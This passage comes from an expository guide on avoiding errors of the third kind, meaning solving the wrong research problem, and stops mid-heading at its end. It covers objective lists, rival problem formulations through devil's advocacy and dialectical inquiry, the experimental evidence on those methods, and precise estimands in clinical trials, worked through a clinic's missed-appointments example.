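3. Assume that about half is missing, and try to double the list.
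4. If you run out of ideas, try headings such as "short term" and "long term". Then ask colleagues, and leave any published list until last.
5. Ask why each objective matters until you reach an end, and add any new ends you find.
6. Think of several research questions and compare them on the ends alone.

In a team, each person should complete the second and third steps alone, because discussion draws people toward the ideas they have just heard. Structured debate is more useful later, when the team has rival statements of the problem to argue about.

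Suppose a doctoral student in public health has access to a clinic's records and plans to study which patients miss appointments. In 18 months, the clinic's director will decide whether to hire someone to phone patients the day before. The student's list might look like this:

| Found | Objective | Why it matters | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Find out which patients miss appointments | The clinic could remind them | Means |
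| First attempt | Use records that already exist | The project would take less time | Means |
| First attempt | Publish two papers | They would help in getting a research job | Means |
| First attempt | Finish before funding ends in three years | Wanted for itself here | End |
| Second attempt | Help patients get treatment sooner | Wanted for itself | End |
| Second attempt | Avoid making care harder to get for poorer patients | Wanted for itself | End |
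| Second attempt | Have a result before the director decides | It could affect the clinic's plans | Means |
| Asking why | Get a research job | Wanted for itself here | End |

The only goal in the first attempt was to meet a deadline. With the full list, the student asks the director what the clinic would do with the results. The clinic already texts every patient, and any caller it hires will phone every patient too, so knowing who misses appointments wouldn't change what it does. A trial of whether phone calls reduce missed appointments could change the director's decision about hiring a caller, provided the student can finish it in time. The list also affects the trial's design, since poorer patients may change phone numbers more often and benefit less from calls.

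If the caller had time to phone only one patient in ten, the original question would become useful again, because the director would need to know which patients to phone.

### When the purpose is missing

The clearest sign of trouble is that no possible answer would change what anyone does. Raiffa's 1982 checklist for policy analysts includes a similar test of whether new information could change the probabilities enough to alter someone's actions. Writing down each possible result and the response to it, as a dry run, makes the test more exact.

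The test doesn't rule out basic research, because an answer can also serve further work. An astronomer's result may affect no practical decision but still change what other astronomers observe next. Wanting to know something for its own sake is also a purpose, so it belongs on the list.

Other signs are visible in the list itself. If every end concerns the researcher's career, the list leaves out the people who are supposed to use the answer. If every objective is easy to count, the researcher may have dropped those that are harder to count, a habit that Raiffa deplored. If someone wrote the list after choosing the question, and the list fits no other question, it is probably a justification for that choice. Raiffa suggested asking whether an analysis is meant to help people make up their minds or to sell a conclusion they have already reached, though he thought either could be legitimate.

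Even an honest list of objectives can go out of date. When Harvard tried to hire Raiffa from Columbia in 1957, he and his wife compared the two universities on ten objectives, and Harvard won easily. He expected to spend most of his time there in the statistics department, but he ended up spending most of it at the business school after discovering its case studies, which were full of real decisions with competing objectives. A researcher who learns that much about a project after starting it should revise the list.

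## Producing rival statements of the problem and testing their assumptions

The student at the clinic replaced one research question with a better one, whether phone calls reduce missed appointments, which a trial could test. The new question could still be wrong, since it assumes that patients miss appointments because they forget them. A student who never considers another explanation may not notice this assumption.

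Much of Ian Mitroff's work on the error of the third kind deals with the difficulty of choosing between rival definitions of a problem. In *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, he and the management scholar Ralph Kilmann admit that no statistic can identify the correct one. They advise organizations to write down at least two very different definitions, debate them, and combine the strengths of each. They believe that uncovering what each side takes for granted requires a debate between the most opposed views.

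A rival formulation is not always necessary to discover an error of the third kind. Kimball's engineer discovered his without one, because a statistic fell outside a printed table. But a wrong formulation often gives no such signal, and it took a second team to expose the ambiguity in the depression study.

A second formulation is also useful because people's first formulations tend to reflect their jobs. Baer, Dirks and Nickerson (2012), in *Microfoundations of Strategic Problem Formulation*, cite a 1958 study in which 83% of sales executives named sales as the most important problem, compared with 29% of executives from other areas. They also cite an analysis of 33 case histories from large American companies, in which 75% of the problems that went through problem solving had to be reformulated. Some of those companies may have reformulated because they learned something along the way,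 but the figure also leaves out wrong formulations that nobody noticed.

The best time to look for a rival statement of the problem is before anyone starts on a solution. Kilmann and Mitroff point out that consultants usually arrive after the organization has defined its problem, and sometimes after it has chosen a solution. By then people have committed themselves, and an outsider will struggle to get them to reconsider the problem.

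### Where to look for a rival

Yadav and Korukonda (1985), in *Management of Type III Error in Problem Identification*, warn that the sources of the error are diverse and often hard to identify. They want managers to learn the major sources and strategies for avoiding them. Mitroff's later book *Smart Thinking for Crazy Times* lists five sources, which Ganzel describes in a review for *Training* magazine. Each suggests a way to produce a rival statement of the problem, as these questions for the clinic show.

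| Mistake on Mitroff's list | Rival question for the clinic |
|---|---|
| Picking the wrong stakeholders | How can patients on the waiting list get the slots that others don't use? |
| Considering too few options | Would a shorter gap between booking and appointment do more than reminders? |
| Phrasing the problem badly, often by leaving out its technical or its human side | What stops patients who remember an appointment from coming? |
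| Setting the boundaries too narrowly | Could some of these appointments take place by phone? |
| Ignoring how a part of the problem relates to the whole | If every patient came, could the doctors see them all? |

In *Avoiding Type III Errors*, a talk for doctoral students in information systems, Rai (2026) warns against studying whatever data are easy to get, and against starting with a method and framing a problem to fit it. One of his examples is a researcher who prompts a language model to classify tickets and writes a paper about its accuracy without considering what problem the organization has. One simple way to produce a rival statement of the problem is to ask what you would study if that dataset or method didn't exist.

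Ganzel objects mainly that Mitroff judges formulations by his own standards. The Make-a-Wish Foundation, a charity for terminally ill children, had agreed to let a dying teenager shoot a wild bear, but backed out after a public outcry. Mitroff called this a textbook case of solving the wrong problem, because the foundation could have interpreted "shooting" as taking a photograph. Ganzel replies that the boy wanted to hunt, that his choice of prey was legal, and that the public was divided.

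She is right about the boy, because a photograph would not have served his purpose. The foundation also needed public support, so Mitroff's version might have suited it better. But he would have to show that from the foundation's own objectives. Otherwise, anyone could call a decision they dislike an error of the third kind.

### Attacking a statement or opposing it with another

In devil's advocacy, a person or group attacks the favored statement of a problem and the assumptions behind it, without having to propose anything better. The others then defend the statement, revise it or give it up.

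Dialectical inquiry requires an alternative statement of the problem. Richard Mason introduced the method in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969), which argues that a good planning technique should expose the assumptions behind a plan and suggest new, more relevant ones. One side presents the favored statement, and the other uses the same data to build an opposing statement on different assumptions. The two then debate in front of the decision-makers.

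In the elevator story, an engineer and a psychologist could use the same complaints to argue opposite sides. A devil's advocate might ask the engineer whether the waits are unusually long. That question could stop the building's owner from paying for new elevators, but it wouldn't lead anyone to think of mirrors.

Cosier (1981), in *Dialectical Inquiry in Strategic Planning*, suggests that people may get the benefits of examining assumptions without having to specify an alternative. That seems plausible when the team's list of formulations already includes the right one. The chance that it doesn't is what we called $q$ earlier. A devil's advocate can show that $q$ is larger than the team thought, but someone has to add a formulation to the list to reduce it.

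Kilmann and Mitroff recommend putting similar people in the same group, so that each group develops its own view fully before meeting the others. In their version of the elevator story, which is set in a hotel, they would gather 15 to 20 people, including engineers, psychologists, interior decorators and some of the guests who had complained. Each group defines the problem separately. After the groups debate, one or two members of each meet to choose a definition or write a combined one.

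### Listing and rating the assumptions

Mason, Mitroff and James Emshoff developed these ideas into a fuller procedure called strategic assumption surfacing and testing. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing*, an online guide from Cambridge, describes five phases:

1. Form groups of six to eight people. Members of a group should get on well with each other, but the groups should differ in knowledge and outlook.
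2. Have each group meet separately and list everything its view takes for granted. It helps to go through the people and organizations with a stake in the issue.
3. Have each group drop any assumption whose opposite would make no significant difference, then rate the rest for importance and certainty.
4. Bring the groups together to present their ratings, allowing only clarifying questions at first. Then debate the combined list. Assumptions that everyone accepts become premises, and the groups try to reword the disputed ones until they agree.
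5. Ask everyone to propose assumptions that would settle the remaining disputes. Investigate whatever is still unresolved, and hold a final debate when the results are in.

The group uses the ratings to decide what to do with each assumption. It can build on the important and certain ones, may need to research the important but uncertain ones, and can usually drop the unimportant ones.

In *Assumptional Analysis*, Kilmann (2011) also has people write down what would have to be true of each stakeholder for their own conclusion to be right, even if the answer looks ridiculous. He treats an assumption as certain if people know that it is true or know that it is false, and as most uncertain when the odds are 50/50. A group may therefore discover that its view depends on an assumption that is definitely false.

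Suppose the clinic's director tries a small version of this. A group of receptionists works with the student's question about phone calls. A group of patients and nurses thinks the clinic should be asking whether evening appointments would help. Part of their combined list might look like this:

| Question | What it assumes | Importance | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would phone calls reduce missed appointments? | Most patients who miss an appointment have forgotten it | High | Uncertain |
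| | Patients answer calls from the clinic | High | Uncertain |
| | Patients get no reminder close to the appointment | High | Certainly false, since a text arrives the evening before |
| | The clinic can afford a caller | High | Certainly true |
| Would evening appointments reduce missed appointments? | Most patients who miss an appointment cannot get away from work or family | High | Uncertain |
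| | Enough doctors would work in the evening | High | Uncertain |
| | Patients prefer evenings to Saturdays | Low | Uncertain |

Each question depends on a different explanation of why patients don't come, so the groups focus on those explanations. During the debate, a receptionist mentions that the text invites patients to reply if they can't make it, but nobody reads the replies until the afternoon. The student checks last month's records and finds that for 90 of the 200 missed appointments, the patient had replied beforehand to say they weren't coming.

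Those 90 patients had not forgotten. Even if all the others had, a perfect reminder could have prevented at most 110 of the 200 missed appointments, or 55%. The clinic can start reading the replies in the morning and offer those slots to other patients, which requires no research. For the rest, the groups draw on what each of them knew and agree on a question neither began with, which is whether a caller who can move the appointment, including to an evening, achieves more than one who only gives a reminder. A trial could compare both kinds of call with the text alone.

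The groups rate their own assumptions, which is the procedure's weak point. If all the groups share a false belief, they will rate it as certain or never write it down. Kilmann's account of one of his workshops suggests how this can happen. He divided 20 experts on organizational change into three groups, specializing in human resources, in culture and relationships, and in formal structure. Their lists of stakeholders still overlapped by about 95%.

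Six representatives then compared the groups' assumptions and found that each specialty assumed the other two had already done their work. The human resources experts, for instance, assumed that the organization had a healthy culture and a sensible structure. The representatives concluded that organizations need all three specialties all the time.

That may be true, but you would expect three kinds of consultant to agree on it anyway. The workshop had no group to argue that a struggling company might need a better product instead. Kilmann is convinced that the day changed how the participants think, though he acknowledges having no traditional scientific results to support this.

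### Procedures that delay the solution

Baer and colleagues explain why simply assembling a mixed team often fails to produce a wider range of formulations. Team members tend to discuss information they already share, because it is easier to communicate than what only one of them knows. Specialists may also use different concepts and misunderstand one another. People with something to gain propose solutions early, because every solution implies a particular formulation. For example, if the head of sales opens a meeting by asking for more salespeople, the team is soon discussing a sales problem.

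Collaborative structured inquiry prohibits a team from discussing solutions until it has finished two phases. In the first, the team lists all the symptoms that seem related to the original trouble. In the second, it lists every cause that might explain one or more of those symptoms, and each cause counts as a formulation of the problem. In both phases, team members write down their ideas alone and then take turns reading them out one at a time. The team must agree unanimously on what to include. Finally, people outside the team review the documents and add whatever is missing.

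Baer and colleagues judge success by how many relevant formulations a team finds and how many of the symptoms these explain. They reject the share of all possible formulations as a measure because nobody can know the total. Their measure is usable but indirect, since a team could find ten relevant causes and miss the most important one. They chose the unanimity rule because majority voting encourages early compromise, but the rule could let one manager keep an embarrassing cause off the list.

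Cummings and Nickerson (2024), in *A Protocol Mechanism for Solving the "Right" Strategic Problem*, turn from teams to the individual decision maker. They use dual process theories, which distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, to develop hypotheses about when people are likely to solve the wrong strategic problem. They derive three criteria that a preventive procedure should meet from these hypotheses, then present a protocol that meets all three and illustrate it with one case study.

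A single case can show how to use the protocol and make its benefits plausible, but it can't show that the protocol makes errors less likely, because nobody knows which problem the same people would have solved without it. The evidence for Baer and colleagues' procedure is also limited. They mention preliminary evidence of success from several organizations, but call for empirical tests of their procedure and others like it.

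### What the experiments tested

Researchers have tested the older methods much more often. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviews 52 studies published since Mason's article. The case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favor devil's advocacy. Most participants in the field were practicing managers, and most in the experiments were students working without a leader.

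Many early comparisons used prediction tasks, in which participants learn to estimate a number from several imperfect clues. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which participants received the material affected the results. If so, some of the apparent differences between the two methods may have come from how researchers presented them.

Other experiments used business cases. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984), participants made recommendations for a company described in a case. Some received only an expert's analysis and proposals, while others received a devil's advocate or dialectical treatment, either in writing or on video. These others read or watched a disagreement that somebody else had prepared, which is very different from defending your own view against a colleague. Fjermestad concludes that whether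 participation is active or passive affects the results.

In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (1989), Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner had middle managers make decisions in groups. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy, both forms of structured conflict, made better decisions than groups that simply sought consensus, and their members reported rethinking their own assumptions more. The study found no difference between the two conflict methods. With practice, all the groups made better decisions in less time.

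But members of the conflict groups were less willing to accept their group's decision. This matters for a research team, which may spend years on a question that some members argued against. Kilmann and Mitroff expected people to become more committed to a definition by working on it as a group, and this result is evidence against that.

In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995), groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions to a case problem and chose a better one than groups that used dialectical inquiry or relied on an expert. Compared with groups that met face to face, groups that worked by computer came up with more solutions and liked the process better, but they needed more rounds of voting to agree.

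Devil's advocacy may also help when group members have different information, which Baer and colleagues consider typical of mixed teams. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that it improved decisions in such groups. They suspect that the benefit shrinks as the important facts become harder to piece together. They recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism, though other teams may need it more.

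*A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989) statistically combined the results of one collection of studies to settle a dispute about them, and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends partly on how reviewers combine the evidence.

A more basic limitation is that these experiments mostly tested how well people solve a problem, not how well they formulate one. In a prediction task, the experimenter has already decided what to predict. In a business case, participants may still have to work out which of the company's troubles matters most, but the case writer has already chosen the facts. No participant could discover, as the clinic's student did, that the office records contained something nobody had thought relevant.

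This may help to explain why devil's advocacy does so well in experiments. When the problem is given, a group needs to find the flaws in its answer, and a critic can do that without offering a different problem. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about which method is better at preventing errors of the third kind. The field studies are more relevant, but a company that uses dialectical inquiry doesn't learn what it would have decided without it. The managers' reports that they rethought their assumptions are encouraging, although they don't show that the old assumptions were wrong or that the new ones were better.

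### Choosing a method

| Method | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | A critic and a statement to attack | The group repairs the details and keeps the wrong problem |
| Dialectical inquiry | Two sides, each with its own statement | Both sides share a false assumption, so the debate never touches it |
| Assumption surfacing and testing | Several groups, for half a day or more | The groups rate a false belief as certain, or merge their statements to keep everyone happy |
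| Collaborative structured inquiry | A mixed team, a facilitator and outside reviewers | One member blocks an unwelcome cause |

The failures in the table follow from how each method works, and nobody has measured how common they are. The time these methods take is easier to estimate. In *The Robotics Decision*, Smith describes a training exercise in assumption surfacing that takes four groups of three to seven people about three and a half hours, or 42 to 98 person-hours for a practice problem. Kilmann's workshop took 20 people nine hours, or 180 person-hours. Kilmann and Mitroff say the full process isn't worthwhile for simple problems without important consequences.

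All four methods depend on people willing to challenge the favored statement, and some people have reasons not to. Mitroff and Silvers (2009), in *Dirty Rotten Strategies*, argue that many institutions have enormous incentives to let others work out elaborate solutions to the wrong problems. Their examples include American healthcare, which aims to be the most technologically advanced in the world but doesn't deliver top-quality care to the largest number of people. They think nobody can ever be sure whether they are working on the wrong problem, though there are warning signs. Because of such incentives, a group that debates rival formulations should include somebody who gains nothing from any of them.

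A researcher who works alone can still use the main steps. Mitroff and Bonoma argue that an experiment is only as powerful as its basic assumptions are clear, and propose examining those assumptions with the dialectical method. Kilmann (1983) adapts this approach to social science in *A Dialectical Approach to Formulating and Testing Social Science Theories*. In the simplest version, you write down two formulations, list what each one assumes, and investigate the most important assumption that you aren't sure of. It is better to have a colleague who prefers a different question write the second formulation, because people seldom argue well for a view they have already rejected.

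## Fixing the exact quantity to be found before choosing a method

The groups at the clinic agreed to find out whether a caller who can move appointments achieves more than one who only gives reminders. As with the fuel and depression data, two statisticians could still reach opposite conclusions without making a mistake in the calculations. One might count an appointment moved to next month as a success because the slot can go to someone else, while the other might count it as a failure because the patient waits longer.

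In 1994, Hand proposed tentative principles for finding the choices that a loosely worded question leaves open. The main ones concern whether the question is about individuals or populations, what to hold constant, which words are ambiguous, and whether the aim is practical or explanatory.

### Individuals or populations

Suppose three patients would get the following scores under two treatments, where a higher score is better:

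| | Treatment A | Treatment B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Patient 2 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Patient 3 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Two of the three patients do better under A. But if you draw one A score and one B score at random, the A score is higher in only three of the nine possible pairings (2 against 1, 4 against 1, and 4 against 3).

This matters for the Wilcoxon test, a common way to compare two separate groups of patients. Hand explains that it tests whether a randomly chosen score under A beats a randomly chosen score under B more than half the time. If a population had equal numbers of these three kinds of patient, a large trial using the test would therefore favor B, even though most patients would do better under A.

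Comparing averages avoids this trap, because the difference between the averages always equals the average difference, which is −1 here. But it measures how much patients gain on average, not how many of them gain. Patient 3's large loss under A outweighs two small gains, so a health service that has to give everyone the same treatment might reasonably choose B.

If each patient receives only one treatment, a trial can't show how many would do better under A than under B. It would show that A produces scores of 0, 2 and 4 and that B produces 1, 3 and 5, but not which scores belong to the same person. If the pairs are 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, everyone does better under B. But the trial data would be the same if the scores were paired so that some patients did better under A.

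Researchers can sometimes get around this by giving each patient both treatments in turn, or by matching similar patients. Otherwise they have to make an assumption, such as that one treatment is better for everyone. That assumption is false for the patients in the table, but no one could tell from the trial's own data. Hand advises asking early on whether you care about a "difference between distributions" or a "distribution of differences".

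### What to hold constant

Hand also uses figures from a psychiatric hospital, which show the proportion of patients who were men:

| | 1970 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 255 of 429 (59.4%) | 156 of 258 (60.5%) |
| 65 and over | 88 of 310 (28.4%) | 82 of 257 (31.9%) |
| All patients | 343 of 739 (46.4%) | 238 of 515 (46.2%) |

The proportion of men rose in both age groups but fell slightly overall, because older patients, most of whom were women, went from 42% of the total to 50%. A manager dividing beds between men's and women's wards needs the overall figures. Someone who wants to know whether men became a larger share of patients of a given age has to hold age constant.

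Sometimes people argue over what to hold constant when neither choice would answer the original question. In 1967, the psychologist Frederic Lord described a hypothetical study of how a university's dining hall food affects students, and whether it affects men and women differently. The researchers weigh everyone in September and again in June. Suppose the men average 70 kg both times and the women 55 kg. Suppose also that students drift toward the average for their sex, so that someone who starts 10 kg away from it tends to end 6 kg away.

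One statistician compares men's and women's average weight change, finds it is zero for both, and reports no difference. Another compares men and women who started at the same weight. Among students who weighed 60 kg in September, the men average 64 kg in June and the women 58 kg, so the men seem to have gained more.

Both calculations are correct, but neither shows how the food affected the students' weight. The researchers would need to know what the students would have weighed on a different diet, and nobody in the study ate one. Hand notes that estimating those weights takes extra assumptions that nobody can test.

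### Ambiguous words

Before the 1994 baseball strike in the United States, players and team owners disagreed about the players' average salary. Hand points out in his Significance article that such a disagreement can easily arise if one side uses the median and the other uses the mean. In a company with a median salary of $20,000 and a mean of $100,000, the median is a better guide to what a typical employee earns. Multiplying the mean by the number of employees gives the total wage bill.

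Choosing a statistical method can change the quantity being measured without anyone noticing. Analysts often take logarithms of skewed data so that a standard test will work better, but they are then comparing average logarithms instead of ordinary averages. Suppose one firm pays its two workers $10,000 and $90,000, and another pays both of its workers $30,000. The average logarithm is the same for both firms, although the first firm's wage bill is two-thirds higher.

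If a researcher can't decide which meaning they want, Hand suggests looking for a realistic assumption under which the different meanings give the same answer. For example, the mean and median are equal in a symmetric distribution. This approach at least makes the assumption visible. Assuming symmetry wouldn't help with salaries, which are rarely symmetric, and Hand warns against accepting an unreasonable assumption just to avoid the decision.

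### Practical or explanatory aims

Suppose doctors want to test a drug that makes tumors more sensitive to radiotherapy, and patients must take it for 30 days before radiotherapy starts. Should the comparison group start radiotherapy immediately or also wait 30 days?

If the comparison group starts radiotherapy immediately, the trial answers a practical question about which plan doctors should use. If that group also waits a month, the two groups differ only in the drug, so the trial answers an explanatory question about what the drug does. The answers could conflict, because a drug that makes radiotherapy more effective might still not be worth a month's delay.

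The aim also affects how to count people who drop out. Hand cites a trial of two antibiotics for stomach ulcers in which 11 patients in each group withdrew because of side effects.

| | Drug 1 | Drug 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered, leaving out those who withdrew | 11 of 18 (61%) | 13 of 15 (87%) | 26 points |
| Recovered, counting withdrawals as failures | 11 of 29 (38%) | 13 of 26 (50%) | 12 points |

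Which errors are worth avoiding also depends on the aim. Hand took the distinction from a textbook by Daniel Schwartz, Robert Flamant and Joseph Lellouch, who argued that Type I errors don't matter in a purely practical trial. If two treatments are equally effective, cost the same and have similar side effects, a doctor who wrongly believes that one is better does no harm by choosing it. The doctor mainly needs to avoid choosing the worse treatment, which is a directional error.

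The labels are easy to confuse. Hand concedes that the distinction is hard to summarize, and in his list of principles he seems to swap the labels, linking the practical aim to patients who stick to the protocol. It is safer to state exactly which people and treatments you are comparing.

### The clarity test

Ronald Howard, the Stanford professor who named decision analysis, suggested the clarity test as a quick way to check whether a question is exact. The test involves an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every fact, including what will happen and what would have happened otherwise, but who won't interpret anything. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means.

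The clinic's question about the two kinds of caller fails. The clairvoyant would have to ask what "achieves more" means, which patients count, and what to do about people who never pick up the phone. A better version would be:

*Of the adults with appointments at this clinic between January and June, how many more per hundred would see a doctor within four weeks of their original date if the clinic assigned all of them to a caller who can move appointments, instead of one who only gives reminders?*

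This definition settles the dispute between the two statisticians, because moving an appointment now counts as a success only if the patient is seen within four weeks. It also includes patients who don't answer, which suits a director who will have to pay the caller whether or not they pick up. The clairvoyant might still ask how many times the caller tries each number, but you can stop adding detail when the remaining ambiguity couldn't change the decision.

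A weakness of the test is that you have to think of the clairvoyant's questions yourself. Someone who believes "missed appointment" has only one meaning won't think to ask about it, so it helps to have a colleague play the clairvoyant.

### The parts of an estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, stated independently of the method used. The method is called the estimator, and the number it produces is the estimate. Medical researchers have developed the most detailed rules for writing estimands, in ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). ICH is an international council that sets common standards for drug regulators and pharmaceutical companies.

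In *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are*, Cro, Kahan and colleagues (2022) illustrate the five parts of an estimand with a trial of the drug anakinra in patients with palmoplantar pustulosis, a skin disease of the palms and soles.

| Part | In the anakinra trial |
|---|---|
| Population | Patients with a confirmed diagnosis who meet the trial's entry criteria |
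| Treatments | Anakinra or a placebo |
| Outcome | Change in a severity score after eight weeks |
| Intercurrent events | Use the score even if the patient stopped treatment or took something else as well |
| Summary | Difference between the average changes in the two groups |

The estimate was −1.65 points, with a 95% interval from −4.77 to 1.47. A doctor can see from the estimand that this number estimates the effect of assigning patients to anakinra, including those who stop taking it.

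Intercurrent events are the least familiar part. They happen after treatment starts, and they change what a measurement means or prevent it from existing at all, as death does. ICH distinguishes them from missing data. A patient who switches drugs has had an intercurrent event, whereas a patient who leaves the study and never returns for the final measurement has missing data. ICH describes five ways to deal with intercurrent events, and each leads to a different question. If some patients stop taking a drug, for example, the questions are:

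| Strategy | Question |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How do people do if doctors assign them the drug, whether or not they stop? |
| Hypothetical | How would they have done if nobody had stopped? |
| Composite | How many people improve and also keep taking the drug? |
| While on treatment | How do people do up to the point when they stop? |
| Principal stratum | How well does the drug work in people who would be able to keep taking it? |

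The principal stratum differs from the group of patients who happened to stay on their treatment. People who can tolerate one drug may differ from people who can tolerate another, so comparing those who stayed mixes the drugs' effects with differences between the patients. In the ulcer trial, leaving out patients who withdrew therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the antibiotics.

Hypothetical questions need particular care. ICH gives the example of "if the patient does not take additional medication", which could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient didn't need it. The phrase fails the clarity test, and the two meanings describe very different patients.

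In a diabetes trial that Cro and colleagues cite, researchers compared weekly and daily insulin using two estimands. The first was the difference in long-term blood sugar there would be if everyone followed the treatment plan and took nothing else, estimated at 0.18 percentage points. The second was the difference regardless of what patients took, estimated at 0.09. Both estimates were small and neither was statistically significant, so the choice of estimand probably mattered less here than the twofold gap suggests.

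ICH wants researchers to base the estimand on the trial's objective, not on the data or the method of analysis. In practice, they may have to revise the estimand because some quantities can't be estimated reliably. If a team chooses a treatment policy estimand for this reason, ICH recommends also reporting the estimand that doctors would find more relevant, along with its limitations. Readers can then see that the method influenced the question.

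### How often trials make their question clear

Cro and colleagues looked for the main estimand in 255 randomized trials that six leading medical journals published in 2020. Four articles tried to state it, and none did so completely. Experienced statisticians could work out the estimand from the reported methods in 117 trials (46%). Ordinary doctors would presumably be able to do this less often.

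Intercurrent events caused most of the confusion. They occurred in 95% of the trials, but the reviewers could tell how the researchers had handled them in only 49%. Of the 24 trials where some patients died and the reviewers could tell how the researchers had handled the deaths, 19 estimated what would have happened if nobody had died.

One trial reported that the drug baricitinib, taken with a steroid cream, reduced how much eczema interfered with daily activities. The researchers had discarded all measurements taken after a patient stopped treatment or needed rescue medication, and their statistical model implicitly filled in what would have happened otherwise. The result was therefore an estimate of the drug's effect if every patient had kept taking it and nobody had received rescue medication. Readers can easily mistake such a result for the effect in ordinary practice, because the analysis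 included everyone in the trial.

Most of the trials in this review probably began before ICH finished its guideline in 2019, so later work is a fairer test of whether it helped. Clark, Wicentowski and colleagues (2025), in *Are estimands being correctly used?*, searched 29,212 applications for ethical approval in the United Kingdom. The share that tried to define an estimand rose from 0.1% before the draft guideline to 2.1% in the year after the final version, but the proportion of these that defined it correctly hardly changed.

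Of the protocols with estimands, 43% mistakenly defined the population as whichever patients would end up in the analysis. The population should be defined before the analysis is chosen because, as *Estimands in published protocols of randomised trials* explains, a researcher may want to know about everyone in a trial even if the analysis has to leave some of them out.

The applications in that search stop at the end of 2020, but more recent trials don't look much better. Piazza, Wallace and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating estimand considerations in adaptive trials*, reviewed 146 protocols and analysis plans published in 2023 for trials that can change their design partway through. Five stated the main estimand, and three of those stated it in full.

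Bi, Copas and Kahan (2026), in *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials*, found no stated estimands in 73 trials that assigned whole groups, such as schools or clinics, to a treatment. In 63% of these trials, they couldn't tell whether the result was an average over people or over groups. These averages can differ widely. Suppose a program cuts missed appointments by 10 percentage points at a clinic with 100 patients and by 2 points at one with 900. The average effect is 6 points over clinics but 2.8 points over patients.

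Researchers now have more guidance, including the *CRT-Estimands Framework*, which extends ICH's approach to cluster-randomised trials. But they are under little pressure to use it. According to *Defining estimands in anaesthesia clinical trials*, the 2025 versions of the standard checklists for trial reports and protocols still don't require researchers to state an estimand.

These reviews are good evidence that published questions are often unclear. They don't measure whether researchers who write down an estimand go on to ask better questions, or whether doctors make better decisions as a result.

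### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018) suggests how much an unclear question could matter. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same data and asked them whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin.

The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for players with dark skin, to 2.93, meaning almost three times the odds. The median was 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency for players with dark skin to get more red cards, and nine found no significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the variation in the estimates.

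Many readers took this as a sign that honest, competent researchers can get almost any answer from the same data. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, argued that the teams' answers differed mainly because the research question was unclear and the teams interpreted it in different ways.

The question might be whether darker-skinned players get more red cards for any reason, or whether a referee would punish the same foul more harshly if the player had darker skin. If darker-skinned players more often play in positions that involve hard tackles, someone asking about bias should hold position constant, while someone asking only who gets more red cards should not.

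When Auspurg and Brüderl reanalyzed the data with a clear question and a precisely defined quantity, the results fell within a narrow range. This makes their explanation plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the original spread came from the question alone. They also used causal reasoning to decide which analyses were acceptable, and that would narrow the range even if all 29 teams had understood the question the same way. The two highest original estimates also had very wide margins of error, so the full range overstates the disagreement.

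A more direct test would randomly assign teams either the loose question or an exact estimand, then compare how much the answers vary within each group. Even then, close agreement would show only that the teams had answered the same question.

### Exact and still wrong

Schwartz and Carpenter's *The right answer for the wrong question* (1999) describes a Type III error in public health that an exact estimand would not prevent. Researchers want to know why a problem is more common in one population than in another, or why it has grown over time, but they study why some individuals within a single population have it and others don't. The paper's examples are homelessness, obesity and infant mortality.

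Suppose a town has 100 households and 90 homes, with one household to a home, so ten households must go without a home. Twenty of the 100 households include someone with a serious illness. Eight of those 20 are homeless, compared with two of the other 80. The risk of homelessness is 40% with illness and 2.5% without it, so illness multiplies the risk by 16.

A researcher could define this comparison exactly enough to pass the clarity test, and the estimate could be perfectly accurate. The comparison explains a good deal about which households are homeless. But curing every illness would still leave ten households without a home, though perhaps a different ten, because there would still be only 90 homes for 100 households. The comparison might wrongly suggest that the cure would bring everyone's risk down to 2.5% and leave only two or three households homeless.

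A larger survey of the town would not reveal the mistake. The shortage of homes is the same for all 100 households, so it can't explain any difference between them. To see its effect, the researcher has to compare towns with different numbers of homes, or the same town at different times.

According to *Historical perspective*, the epidemiologist Leonard Syme began by asking "what's the question?" and taught his students to separate why one group has a higher rate of disease than another from why one individual gets sick and another doesn't. He thought most research in his field dealt with individuals.

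Real homelessness is more complicated than the example because people can share homes and builders can build more. O'Flaherty (2002), in *"Causes" of Homelessness*, notes that studies comparing cities get systematically different results from studies comparing individuals. He explains this with a model in which people become homeless only when several misfortunes coincide. In this model, personal circumstances and the housing market can both matter, and a study of individuals in one city may miss how much one depends on the other.

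The study of illness could help a charity decide which families to contact first, but it would mislead a town council that wanted fewer homeless families overall. Nobody could tell these cases apart by reading the estimand alone. Likewise, neither Cro and colleagues nor Clark and colleagues could check whether the trials' questions were the ones the investigators had meant to ask.

The statistician John Tukey wrote in 1962 that the wrong question "can always be made precise". The council therefore has to compare the estimand with what it wants to achieve. A more useful estimand would be how many fewer households would be homeless next January if the town added five homes. In the simplified town, that number is five.

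## Deciding how much checking to do before solving

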